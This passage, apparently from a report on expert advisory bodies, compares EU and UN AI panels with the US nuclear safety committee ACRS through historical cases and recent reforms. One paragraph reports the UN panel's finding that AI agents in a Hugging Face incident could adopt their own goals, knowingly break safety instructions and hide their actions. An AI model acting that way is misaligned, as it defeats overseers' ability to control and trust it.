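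The panel's rules of procedure could settle this. They must set out how the panel will apply the regulation's principles on transparency and confidentiality, and the European Commission must publish them. But the Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, contains no rules of procedure and no opinions. The panel may have adopted rules that are published elsewhere or not yet published. The lack of opinions is less surprising, since the members were still planning their first work in late November. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether members may attach a dissent or whether silence counts as a vote.

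### The UN panel's brief

Another panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its view of the Hugging Face incident within about two months. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel released its first thematic brief, which was on the incident. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" rather than wait for editing, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

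The panel saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the incident's immediate lesson, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control such agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

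UN staff do not direct the UN panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The EU panel discussed the same kind of incident on 9 October, but the Commission's page about the panel only lists that meeting's topics, in one sentence. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is a member of both panels and co-chairs the UN one. He could sign public findings in September, but any view he gave the AI Office in October stayed private.

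The UN panel can publish freely partly because it does not advise an enforcement authority and has no legal power to obtain companies' records. It is also supposed to avoid prescribing policy. OpenAI and governments can ignore its findings without giving a reason. The EU panel has to be more careful about publishing evidence in a particular case, but it could publish a general assessment like the UN panel's, without confidential information.

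### For and against publicity

Publication makes it harder for a regulator to suppress advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission tried to do in 1956 with the ACRS's letter on the Fermi reactor. A regulator that has to publish such a letter can still approve the reactor, but people will ask why. In the dispute over one-way connections, readers can see both the committee's argument and the reasons for rejecting it, and decide who was right.

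Openness also lets outsiders correct the experts or add to their evidence. When the ACRS reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, it discussed concerns raised by an academic at Duke University. Bowen and colleagues report that the committee examined one of these concerns in detail and concluded that Westinghouse's figures were cautious enough. People from Michigan phoned in to the committee's meeting on the Palisades restart to explain their worries.

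The most serious objection is that experts may become less candid if companies and journalists will read every sentence. This is hard to test because experts rarely publish what they leave out. The Part 53 letter offers some evidence. The Breakthrough Institute, an American group that supports nuclear power, reports in *Former Nuclear Regulator Expresses Concerns with Preliminary 10 CFR Part 53* that members deleted many of their stronger reservations because "the train has left the station". They also deleted language endorsing the rule. One member questioned whether the commissioners wanted to hear the committee's honest assessment.

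The letter was therefore less candid than the members' discussion. But the members said they cut the stronger passages because the staff were about to send the draft to the commissioners. Keeping the letter secret would not have given them more time. They might have kept those passages if they had expected the commissioners to act on them. Publicity probably makes some experts more cautious, but it can also protect them, because a regulator would look bad if it dropped an adviser soon after publishing that adviser's criticism.

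Publication can also mislead people. In its July 2026 letter, the committee warned the NRC about a proposed measure that estimates radiation doses as if safety equipment had failed on a large scale. The measure only helps designers decide how robust the equipment should be, but the public might mistake a high estimate for a forecast. Experts can reduce this risk by explaining their figures, as the committee suggested.

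Secrets in a document justify withholding part of it more than they justify withholding all of it. Over four recent fiscal years, 55 percent of ACRS meetings were fully open, 38 percent were partly closed and only 7 percent were entirely closed. AI advisers may have to withhold more, because a description of how a model breaks into hospital computers could help a criminal do the same, whereas few readers of an ACRS letter could do anything dangerous with it.

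Early publication may also put unfair pressure on the regulator. If the EU panel published an opinion that a model should leave the market, customers might abandon it before the provider had responded to the evidence. Officials might then order a withdrawal mainly because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. Publishing the opinion only after the decision avoids this pressure, but it gives officials who dislike an opinion a reason to postpone the decision.

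A fixed delay would be better for opinions about a particular model. The secretariat could announce at once that an opinion existed, then publish it after 90 days whether or not the AI Office had decided. While a weakness remained unfixed, the secretariat could withhold details that would help an attacker. Opinions about general subjects, such as how to test models for hacking ability, need no delay.

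### Publication without a reply, and a reply without publication

| Document | Publication | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| ACRS recommendation for a new rule | Required | Required within 90 days, with reasons if the NRC declines or postpones it |
| ACRS letter on a reactor licence | Required, except for classified material | Usual if the letter recommends action |
| EU panel's opinion | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
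| EU panel's request for a provider's documents | Not required | Reasons required if the AI Office refuses |
| EU qualified alert | Probably not required | Decision required, but not reasons |
| UN panel's brief | Published by the panel | Nobody has to answer |

Advice that officials don't answer can still be useful, because a journalist or a court can ask about it later. But officials can avoid its most difficult point by never mentioning it. An internal NRC inquiry after the Three Mile Island accident made a similar complaint that the boards conducting licensing hearings did not have to consider the recommendations in the ACRS's letters, even though the letters were public.

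When the AI Office refuses to request a provider's documents, it tells the panel why in private, which helps the panel improve its next request. But the public can't judge whether the refusal was reasonable, and panel members who think it wasn't may find it hard to say so without disclosing confidential information.

The Commission could adopt the NRC's 90-day rule for any panel opinion that recommends a specific action. The AI Office would have to state whether it accepted each recommendation and give reasons when it didn't. This would take time from a small staff, but the panel could waive the reply when it didn't need one, as the ACRS did in July 2026. If the reasons depended on a provider's secrets, the Office could give the full answer to the rapporteur and publish a shorter one.

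## Whether expert advice changed nuclear safety decisions

A regulator can publish its experts' advice, answer every point and still do what it had already planned. Judging whether the advice mattered requires following a particular warning for years to see what happened to the reactors. Five warnings, four American and one French, are documented well enough to do this. The results range from a design that changed within months to a warning that never reached the people who needed it.

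### A bursting reactor vessel, 1965

A reactor's fuel sits in a thick steel vessel, which in most power reactors also holds water under high pressure. The vessel is surrounded by the containment, a structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. In the early 1960s, designers planned containments for a broken pipe but not for a burst vessel, which they considered too unlikely to plan for. A burst could throw fragments through the containment and leave nothing to hold cooling water around the fuel.

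The ACRS first asked in 1961 whether years of neutron bombardment would damage the steel of reactor vessels. Nuclear News reports that concern grew after a very large heat exchanger failed during a test in 1964, at a temperature near the point where its steel turned brittle. During the Dresden-2 review, the committee's members wrote a separate letter on vessels, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), which their chairman, W. D. Manly, sent to the AEC on 24 November 1965.

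The members agreed with the industry that a burst was very unlikely. They still wanted the industry and the AEC to improve their stress analysis, inspect vessels better in the factory and in service, and learn more about how flaws grow. They also recommended developing ways to limit the harm if a vessel did burst, such as a containment that could withstand the pressure and the fragments, or a cooling system that could keep working after the vessel had moved and split. They saw no undue hazard at the time, but thought such designs would become "desirable, even prudent" as companies built more and larger reactors closer to cities.

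Reactor designers had reasonable grounds for their confidence. They made and inspected vessels with great care, and pressurised them only when the steel was warm enough not to be brittle. Large vessels built to the same engineering code also had an excellent record, though few of them had spent decades next to a reactor core.

The following June, the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox held a two-day seminar on vessels for the AEC at its new factory in Indiana. *Babcock & Wilcox Seminar on Reactor Pressure Vessels* (Woodard, 1966) lists a committee member, Harold Etherington, among those present. Over the next decade, American rules came to require tougher steel, regular inspections, and test samples inside reactors to show how fast the vessels were becoming brittle.

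The regulator therefore acted on the advice about preventing reactor vessels from bursting. It did not require ordinary power reactors to be able to survive a burst, which it still considers too unlikely to design for. No vessel in an American power reactor has burst. That could be because the inspections worked, or because the designers were right in 1965 that a burst was too unlikely to design for.

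### Melting fuel and emergency cooling, 1966

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and a larger reactor produces more of it. By the mid-1960s, the proposed plants were so powerful that the ACRS worried about a pipe breaking and the emergency cooling failing. The fuel could then melt and break through the containment, which people had regarded as the last reliable barrier.

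The committee spent much of the summer of 1966 on two large reactors, Indian Point 2 near New York City and Dresden 3 in Illinois. Its letters on the reactors, held by the ACRS and the NRC, show that it discussed each one at four full meetings and at subcommittee meetings. It discussed both at a special meeting on 4 and 5 August.

The members pressed for better emergency cooling, and the manufacturers responded quickly. By August, General Electric had proposed a second system for flooding Dresden 3's core, according to Nuclear News. It also proposed valves that would automatically lower the reactor's pressure so that low-pressure pumps could inject water. Later that year, Westinghouse introduced accumulators, tanks of pressurised water that empty into the reactor without pumps when its pressure falls.

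The committee sent its letters on both reactors on 16 August, according to the NRC's *ACRS 1966 Letter Reports*. For Indian Point 2, the committee asked to see the final design of the emergency cooling before the company made irrevocable commitments to build it. The board that held the licensing hearing noted that the committee had not raised this concern in earlier reports.

Better cooling made a meltdown less likely, but the committee's members also wanted to know what could be done if the cooling failed. At their urging, the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a former member. The task force reported in October 1967 that emergency cooling was reliable and a meltdown improbable, but it acknowledged that the containment could fail if the cooling didn't work.

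The committee was not satisfied, and on 26 February 1968 it strongly recommended studying whether protective measures against a melted core would work. It also called for a "vigorous program" of research into how such an accident would develop. The AEC responded with research but did not require new reactors to be able to contain molten fuel. That research included the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first major attempt to calculate the probability of severe accidents.

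Of the five cases, the advice on cooling most clearly led to changes in a reactor's equipment. General Electric proposed the additions while the reactor was still under review, and the AEC then licensed reactors with them. Cooling remained controversial, and in 1973 the AEC adopted a formal rule after long hearings at which some scientists from its own laboratories disputed its calculations. The AEC followed only part of the advice on melting itself.

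### Small leaks and a misleading gauge, 1977–79

The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks contributed more to the danger of a meltdown than large ones, mainly because they were more likely. But the industry and the NRC, which had by then replaced the AEC, still concentrated on large pipe breaks. Operators' training and instructions prepared them poorly for one kind of small leak.

In many reactors, a tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure of the cooling water. It connects to the reactor's pipes and normally holds water with steam above it. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. If a valve at the top of the tank sticks open, the pressure falls and water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The steam pushes water up into the tank, so the gauge shows a rising level while the reactor is losing water.

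A valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. The operators saw the water level rise and turned off the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the fuel was unharmed because the reactor was at only 9 percent of full power. One of the operators later wrote in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that they turned the pumps off because "we were told to do it that way".

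The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, later traced what became of such warnings. Several people had understood the danger:

- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority and a consultant to the ACRS, analysed small leaks in 1977 and saw that the pressuriser level could mislead operators. He gave a draft to a committee member, Jesse Ebersole, who raised the question in the review of Pebble Springs, a plant proposed for Oregon.
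- In January 1978 an NRC official wrote that operators might wrongly cut off the emergency water. The NRC did not pass this on to the plants.
- In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the Davis-Besse reactor, asked his company to tell operators to leave the pumps on. He warned that the same event at full power could have uncovered the fuel.
- James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pursued the Davis-Besse event, finally got a meeting with two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

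Nobody had ruled that these people were wrong. Some of Dunn's colleagues worried that leaving the pumps on would fill the system completely with water and might damage it. The company still had not settled the question a year later. The committee had apparently sent the commissioners no letter about it.

Six days after Creswell's meeting, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, another Babcock & Wilcox design. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. About half the core melted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps on.

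In its letter after the Three Mile Island accident, the committee recommended new analyses "as soon as possible" of accidents with small leaks, down to the smallest that could matter, according to the NRC's copy. It also wanted computer codes that could reproduce the accident. In November, Michelson (1979) found in *Adequacy of TMI-2 Emergency Procedures* that the plant's procedure for pressuriser failures should have applied, but was unacceptable for a leak at the top of the pressuriser. The procedure for a loss of coolant described confusing symptoms. The NRC set up an office to study operating experience and made Michelson its first director.

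### Why Three Mile Island is the hardest case

The committee's warning was too weak to matter, even though Michelson's analysis was right and had reached one of its members. Each person who understood the problem passed it to someone else, but nobody had to turn it into an instruction for operators by a particular date. The usual explanations for failed advice do not fit well, because Michelson was independent of the reactor's manufacturer and wrote down what he thought, and no official suppressed his analysis.

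Ebersole's question may also have seemed less urgent because it arose over Pebble Springs, a plant that was years from operating and was never built. Similar reactors were already running, and their operators needed the answer immediately. A committee that works mainly through applications for new plants can easily link a warning to a planned reactor when it is more urgent for those already running.

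An earlier warning had more effect. In January 1969, another of the committee's consultants asked what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down when it should. The committee soon raised the question in its letters on the Hatch and Brunswick plants, according to Nuclear News. Those letters, which the law required the regulator to publish, gave it a recommendation to answer. Even so, the NRC did not adopt a rule until 1984, the year after the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

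At that pace, a letter sent in late 1977 about small leaks would not have produced a new rule before March 1979. But operators needed only a page telling them not to trust the pressuriser level alone, rather than a new rule or new equipment. The NRC sent plants instructions about the accident within days, so a formal letter asking for such a notice might have been enough.

### Diluted boron in the NuScale reactor, 2020

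The company NuScale designed a small reactor that produces about 50 megawatts of electricity, to be installed in groups of up to twelve. In an emergency, valves open, steam condenses on the cold wall of the surrounding steel container, and the water flows back to the fuel without pumps.

The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction stopped. When the water boils, almost all the boron stays behind, so the condensed steam is nearly pure water. Some of it collects in the downcomer, the space around the core through which water returns to the fuel. If a mass of this diluted water suddenly moved into the core, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

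The NRC's staff asked about boron before the ACRS did. NuScale answered the staff's questions in September 2018 and sent revised answers in July and November 2019. But according to the NRC, the company did not record its failure to deal with dilution properly until 27 February 2020, after ACRS meetings had drawn attention to the downcomer. NuScale then added holes to the riser, the tube above the core, so that water would mix better, and changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling.

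In its letter *NuScale Areas of Focus* (1 June 2020), the ACRS said it would not reach a final conclusion on safety until NuScale had resolved the problem of accidents caused by diluted boron "to our satisfaction". NuScale had estimated the chance of core damage at 3 in 10 billion per reactor per year of operation, more than 300,000 times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The committee replied that NuScale could not yet substantiate such a large margin, because its calculation left out those accidents.

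The staff answered on 1 July in the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020). They promised to ensure that the risk study reflected NuScale's solution. They responded to the committee's refusal to reach a conclusion only by saying that they acknowledged its "viewpoint".

According to an NRC transcript of one meeting, a member said the design changes had solved the problem for the reactor's ordinary backup cooling, but that the concern was now dilution after the emergency valves had opened. By then the water level would be below the new holes, and operators who later tried to refill the reactor might push diluted water into the core.

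#### A dissent inside the NRC

The committee's questions led an NRC engineer to examine what operators might do. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, calculated that spraying cold water into the top of the reactor could draw diluted water through the whole core in less than a minute. Lu's preliminary estimate of the resulting boost to the chain reaction was about 21 dollars, a unit in which one dollar is enough for power to rise almost instantly.

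Lu estimated the chance of core damage from three numbers. Emergency cooling would start at least once in 1,000 years, the fuel would be vulnerable for a third of each cycle, and operators would make the relevant mistake between once in 1,000 and once in 100 occasions. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 0.33 and 3.3 in a million per year. The top of Lu's published range is ten times higher, presumably because emergency cooling might start more often than once in 1,000 years.

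Even the lowest figure was about 1,000 times NuScale's estimate. The highest was still below the NRC's benchmark, so the figures alone did not show that the reactor was too dangerous to approve. Lu objected that NuScale had not analysed the worst cases, which the rules required it to do, and formally refused to agree with those parts of the staff's evaluation. As a remedy, Lu suggested a device that would add boron without pumps, and thought NuScale could design it without delaying the review.

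#### The committee's final letter and what followed

In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor*, dated 29 July 2020, the ACRS supported approval and found reasonable assurance that companies could operate the reactor without undue risk. Its members still believed that operators' recovery actions might cause core damage. They wanted a stronger technical basis for those actions but left that work to whichever company later applied to build a plant.

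This was a retreat from the letter of 1 June, though not an unreasonable one, because approval of the design did not permit anyone to build or run a reactor, and a later applicant would have to write the operating procedures. Some members also thought NuScale should have finished its work on the steam generators before approval. Some opposed an exemption for a much slower restart of the chain reaction, which the majority considered a negligible risk. The letter gives no vote counts.

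The committee asked to review the recovery strategy when it was ready. Margaret Doane, the head of the NRC's staff, acknowledged this request in writing on 25 August, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. The staff also replied to a separate letter on boron, basing their answer on two research papers. March-Leuba, the committee member who led the work on boron, complained in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020) that the staff had not covered these results in detail when they met the committee. March-Leuba also described three ways of refilling the reactor that apparently nobody had fully analysed, and wanted the memo kept for any future applicant.

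On 4 November the committee told Doane that it disagreed with the staff's answers to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron, but it did not ask for another reply (ACRS, 2020). The NRC certified the design in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

NuScale had meanwhile designed a more powerful successor. It has extra holes and slots in the riser, and baskets of boron, which dissolves into the water once emergency cooling starts. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (May 2025) concluded that NuScale had resolved the problem. The calculated margin was still small, so the committee recommended that NuScale state exactly how cautious its assumptions were. NuScale no longer needed the exemption that had divided the committee in 2020. The NRC approved the new design later that month.

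In 2020, NuScale and the NRC followed only part of the committee's advice. The successor design met almost all of it, and its baskets closely resemble the device Lu proposed. But its reactors produce over 50 percent more heat than the originals, and NuScale might have added the baskets for its own reasons. The committee deserves credit at least for publicly keeping the question open when the staff were ready to close it.

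### Too much carbon at Flamanville 3, 2015–17

On 7 April 2015 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, announced a manufacturing fault that experts could no longer prevent. The steel in the domed top and bottom of the Flamanville 3 reactor vessel contained too much carbon. Tests on a similar dome had found about 0.30 percent, against an intended maximum of 0.22 percent. Extra carbon makes steel less tough, so a crack can spread through it more easily. Samples absorbed an average of 52 joules before breaking, below the required 60.

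The operator, EDF, had installed the vessel in January 2014. Replacing the bottom would have required removing the vessel and much of what had been built around it. Areva, which had made the domes, argued that the steel was still tough enough for any conditions that might occur in the reactor, and cut up similar domes to test this.

IRSN and specialists from ASN examined Areva's evidence together and reported to a standing group of outside experts on nuclear pressure equipment, the nearest French equivalent to the ACRS in this case. The group discussed Areva's method in September 2015 and its results in June 2017. It accepted that the steel was tough enough, although the safety margin was smaller than it should have been.

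ASN agreed in its opinion of 10 October 2017, but required extra inspections for cracks throughout the vessel's life. EDF could inspect the bottom of the vessel, but nobody had shown that it could inspect the top, so ASN said EDF should stop using the top after 2024.

In 2023, ASN extended the deadline, allowing EDF to keep the vessel's old top until the first long maintenance shutdown, planned for 2026. Construction was so late that the reactor did not start until September 2024. The extension was defensible because a reactor that has barely run has put little strain on its vessel.

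ASN followed its experts' advice, but this is weak evidence that the advice influenced its decision, because EDF and Areva also wanted approval and rejecting the vessel would have cost billions of euros. The experts had far more test results than an ordinary review would have given them, but nobody can tell whether they would have accepted the same steel if the vessel had still been in the factory.

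### The results compared

| Case | What the experts wanted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel failure, 1965 | Better prevention, and ways to survive a burst | The regulator required better steel and inspections, but not designs that could survive a burst | Followed in part |
| Emergency cooling, 1966 | Better cooling, and protection against a melted core | Manufacturers added cooling systems; the AEC paid for research on melting | Followed on cooling, in part on melting |
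| Small leaks, 1977–79 | Attention to a misleading water level | No new instructions before the accident | Raised too weakly to matter |
| NuScale, 2020 | Analysis of diluted boron, including operators' mistakes | NuScale changed the design; the NRC left the remaining analysis for later | Followed in part, and almost fully in the successor |
| Flamanville 3, 2015–17 | A decision based on the tested toughness of the steel | ASN accepted the vessel with extra inspections and a time limit on its top | Followed |

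None of the five cases clearly shows a regulator ignoring formal advice. The closest is the 1956 dispute over the Fermi reactor, but the AEC still made the permit conditional on further safety work. Regulators more often accepted the cheaper recommendations and studied or postponed the rest.

### The problem of measuring an adviser's influence

These cases cannot show how often regulators follow advice, because people remember disputes and accidents. No historian has studied the hundreds of letters in which the committee agreed with the staff. The Nuclear News article is a useful history, but its author chose examples of the committee's significant contributions, so it contains more successes than failures.

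Agreement is also hard to interpret. If a committee approves twenty reactors without asking for a change, the designs may have been sound, or the members may have been too timid or tired to object. An outsider would have to re-examine the designs to find out which.

According to the 2023 figures, the NRC had fully adopted or planned to adopt about 85 percent of the ACRS's recommendations. These figures cover a single year and don't account for what the staff would have done without the advice. Suppose a committee makes 100 recommendations and the regulator accepts 85, including 80 that the staff had already planned to adopt. The committee has changed five decisions. If the regulator accepts only 40 of another committee's 100 recommendations, but the staff had planned just ten of those, that committee has changed 30 decisions despite its lower acceptance rate.

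The second committee might still have made things worse. For *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, NRC staff and commissioners. Some blamed the committee for helping to delay modern digital controls in nuclear plants. Others valued its work on new kinds of reactor, such as its support for smaller emergency zones around them. The study comes from a group that promotes advanced nuclear power and wants shorter reviews. But it correctly distinguishes influence from benefit, and a count of accepted recommendations measures neither.

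A count would also miss changes that companies make before the committee writes anything. General Electric improved Dresden 3's cooling before the committee's letter of 16 August 1966, and other designers have probably fixed weaknesses because they expected the committee to question them. The committee also influenced decisions through direct contact with the staff, industry, laboratories and universities, according to a history of its letters held by the NRC. In a March 2026 letter, the ACRS (2026) told the NRC's chairman that it had played "a key role" in bringing about new safety requirements and design improvements. The Dresden 3 case supports this, but the 2026 letter gives no numbers.

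Good advice sometimes has no observable result. In 1964 the committee reviewed a reactor proposed for Malibu, on the Californian coast. Its consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might be, so the members wanted the emergency power supply waterproofed and placed high enough to avoid flooding. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Malibu advice looks excellent in hindsight, but the plant was never built because opponents stopped it, largely over earthquakes.

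Researchers could get better evidence by choosing letters at random instead of starting with famous cases. The NRC's yearly indexes list the committee's letters and many of the staff's replies. For licence applications, researchers could also compare the staff's advanced safety evaluation report with the final version, check each change against the committee's letter and see whether the company altered its design. The advanced report would roughly show what the NRC would have decided without the letter, though the staff wrote it knowing that the committee would read it.

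## How expert bodies are narrowed, merged or abolished

The ACRS could question NuScale's design in 2020 because the law required it to review the application. A government that finds such reviews slow or inconvenient can narrow what its experts review, merge them into the regulator or abolish their organisation. Since 2025, the United States has narrowed the ACRS's work and ended or suspended more than 100 other advisory committees, and France has merged its nuclear TSO with its regulator.

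### The case for a smaller committee role

In the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's 2023 study, Emche and colleagues made a detailed case for narrowing the ACRS. They argue that Congress designed the committee's role for the 1950s, when almost every reactor was new and the AEC's staff had little experience. The United States has since licensed more than 100 reactors cooled by ordinary water. Emche and colleagues think the NRC's staff now know these designs at least as well as some committee members do.

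Their best evidence is that the NRC's staff and the companies often presented twice to much the same people. A subcommittee is supposed to have three to six members who know the subject, and the full committee considers the matter later. But seven to nine members attended each of seven subcommittee meetings between August and October 2022, an average of just over eight. The full committee's October meeting had eight.

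Applicants pay for the time the NRC's staff spend preparing for and attending these meetings. All licensed companies cover the committee's own costs through their annual fees. Interviewees said that the staff rehearsed repeatedly to be able to answer any question on the spot, and that some committee members asked questions out of personal curiosity. The staff also contributed to the delays by often missing the deadline for sending documents four weeks before a meeting. Postponing a meeting could add several months because the committee's calendar was full.

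The attendance figures come from public transcripts, but the complaints about wasted effort come from interviews, some with people who would benefit from cheaper reviews. To reduce costs for companies, Emche and colleagues want Congress to stop the NRC from charging fees to recover the cost of reviews. Taxpayers would then pay for the same number of reviews. They also want Congress to end compulsory review of every application.

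They add that all of the NRC's peers review new reactors without an equivalent of the ACRS. This is misleading, because several of those regulators have a TSO that makes independent calculations, and the French regulator also consulted a standing group of outside experts about the Flamanville 3 vessel.

The argument also depends on the NRC being competent enough to need less checking. In testimony to a House subcommittee, published by the law firm Pillsbury, one of the study's authors later recalled thinking that the agency and its senior managers "did not possess the technical competence needed". The witness now thinks the NRC has improved greatly over three years. But if the criticism was fair in 2023, that was a poor time to rely on the agency's own expertise.

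### The president's order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". According to the NRC, section 4(b) reduces the functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum its statutory obligations require. Its reviews must focus on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy".

A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the committee must still review every application for a commercial power reactor. The order could affect work that the committee did under the NRC's own regulations or by custom. For example, the committee's right to start reviews on its own initiative is in an NRC regulation, which the agency can change without Congress.

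How much work the law requires of the committee, at a minimum, is open to argument. The NRC's flowchart includes reviews of new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, but section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires the committee to advise on the hazards of "existing" reactors. The commissioners can still refer questions about running plants to the committee, but only if they already know what to ask. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the committee apparently never wrote to the commissioners about the misleading water gauge.

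The order also set an 18-month limit for the NRC to decide on a new reactor. A committee review of the same length now takes up a larger share of the process, so it looks slower than before. The committee could finish sooner by starting earlier, but only if the staff gave it finished material earlier.

Meanwhile, the order has added to the work the committee must still do, because the law requires it to advise on proposed safety standards. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents affected by the NRC's reforms. They asked the NRC to describe the committee's part in the rulemakings and to supply all its letters on the reforms, with the staff's replies. Fewer reviews of familiar reactors could give the members time to examine these changes.

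### The House bill

Representative Diana Harshbarger introduced a bill in July 2026 that would have gone further than the order. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would have let the committee review a licence application only "if the Commission specifically requests". Members could have proposed other work but not begun it without a request. The commissioners would also have chosen the committee's chair, whom the members now elect.

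The bill would have left the committee less able to act on its own initiative than the EU's scientific panel, whose members can at least start work without permission. It would also have restored the arrangement that a General Electric lawyer criticised in 1962, in which the people whose work the committee checks have a large say in when it does so.

The bill also directed the committee to focus, where practicable, on issues that relate directly to reactor design, matter for safety, are novel and have not already come before it. Carlyle Michelson's warning about small leaks would have been a poor fit for these criteria. It mattered for safety, but similar reactors were already running, and the remedy was better instructions for operators rather than a new design.

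New members would normally serve no more than two four-year terms. Term limits can make advisers more independent, because members in their last term can't be reappointed and so have less reason to please the commissioners. But the commissioners could make exceptions for a "compelling need", so a member who wanted a third term would still have a reason to please them.

*Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Diana Harshbarger's office, presents the bill as a way to keep routine applications from delaying new technologies. Harshbarger also appealed to competition with China, which is "racing to build reactors", in her office's *Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026).

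Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, supported the narrower focus but opposed the requirement for the NRC's permission, which she said would "silence" the committee. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the committee had independently found problems such as a cooling vulnerability in the NuScale reactor and corrosion in Kairos Power's Hermes 2.

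If the NuScale example refers to diluted boron, it is weaker than it sounds, because the NRC's staff had asked about boron first. Hermes 2 may be the better example because it closely followed a reactor the committee had already reviewed, so a strict rule against repeat reviews might have excluded it. But it also had new equipment for generating electricity, so the commissioners might have requested a review anyway.

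Opponents also doubted that the NRC could manage with less outside advice. Representative Robert Menendez said that more than 400 career staff had left since January 2025, with safety teams among those that lost the most. Those departures undermine the argument that the committee matters less because the staff have become experienced.

The Supreme Court had also ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president could remove the heads of independent agencies. Pallone (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, warned that Democratic support for nuclear legislation would "evaporate" if the administration fired or threatened another NRC commissioner. The ruling matters for the ACRS because the commissioners appoint its members. If the committee could review a reactor only at the commissioners' request, a president who could dismiss them could indirectly prevent a review.

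Pallone thought changes to the bill could meet his objections, and Harshbarger promised to work on them. On 2 September the full House energy committee approved the bill without opposition, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. House discusses new nuclear reactors, permitting reform bills* (2026). The House passed it in the week of 9 November, according to Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026).

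The bill seems to have changed. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* describes it as giving the ACRS "new flexibility to decline" reviews that don't merit its attention. If the final text matches that description, the ACRS would decide which reviews to skip, as the NRC proposed in 1975. That would remove much of Castor's objection. The summary doesn't mention who would choose the chair or whether members could start work on their own initiative.

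After the House vote, the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. It will lapse if it does not get both before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The NRC's November rule

On 12 November, the NRC announced its own change, a rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The rule mentions first-of-a-kind designs and emerging safety issues. Emerging safety issues could include a newly discovered danger in an old reactor, which the House bill's criteria might not cover.

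The NRC chose a direct final rule, which lets an agency skip the usual proposal when it expects no serious objections. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. Even if the NRC had published it on the day of the announcement, it could not have taken effect before 26 January 2027. The choice is surprising because members of Congress had argued publicly about the same subject in July.

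Greg Halnon, the ACRS's chairman, welcomed the rule in a press release as "reflective of our mission". His support is consistent with the committee's own requests, in the 1970s and 1980, for fewer reviews. But the ACRS says it speaks only through its letters, so his remark does not show that the other members agree.

| Text | Effect on the committee | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
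| Executive Order 14300 | Cuts its work to the statutory minimum | In force since May 2025 |
| House bill, as introduced | Reviews only at the commissioners' request | Apparently amended |
| House bill, as the House committee describes it | Lets the ACRS decline reviews | Passed by the House |
| NRC direct final rule | Focuses reviews on novel or safety-significant issues | Announced, but not yet in effect |

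The rule cannot exempt a new power reactor from the committee's review while section 182b remains unchanged. For a repeated design, the members could still write a short letter after one meeting, as they nearly did with some AP1000 projects. The danger is that someone else will decide what counts as novel before the members have looked at the application.

Some reactors now avoid the committee's review, even though its powers have not changed. The Department of Energy can authorise certain test reactors without an NRC licence, so section 182b does not apply to them. Nuclear News reports that test reactors from three start-ups had achieved a sustained chain reaction by 4 July under the department's pilot programme. The chief executive of one of the companies asked Congress to ensure that the NRC could use the resulting data in later licensing. The committee might then not see a design until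 its developer had made the main choices.

### The merger of IRSN and ASN

France had kept its technical support organisation, IRSN, separate from the regulator, ASN, for more than twenty years. In February 2023 the government proposed merging them as it prepared for EDF to build a new series of reactors. The National Assembly rejected the merger in March 2023, but Parliament approved it in a separate law in 2024. The merged body, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), began work on 1 January 2025.

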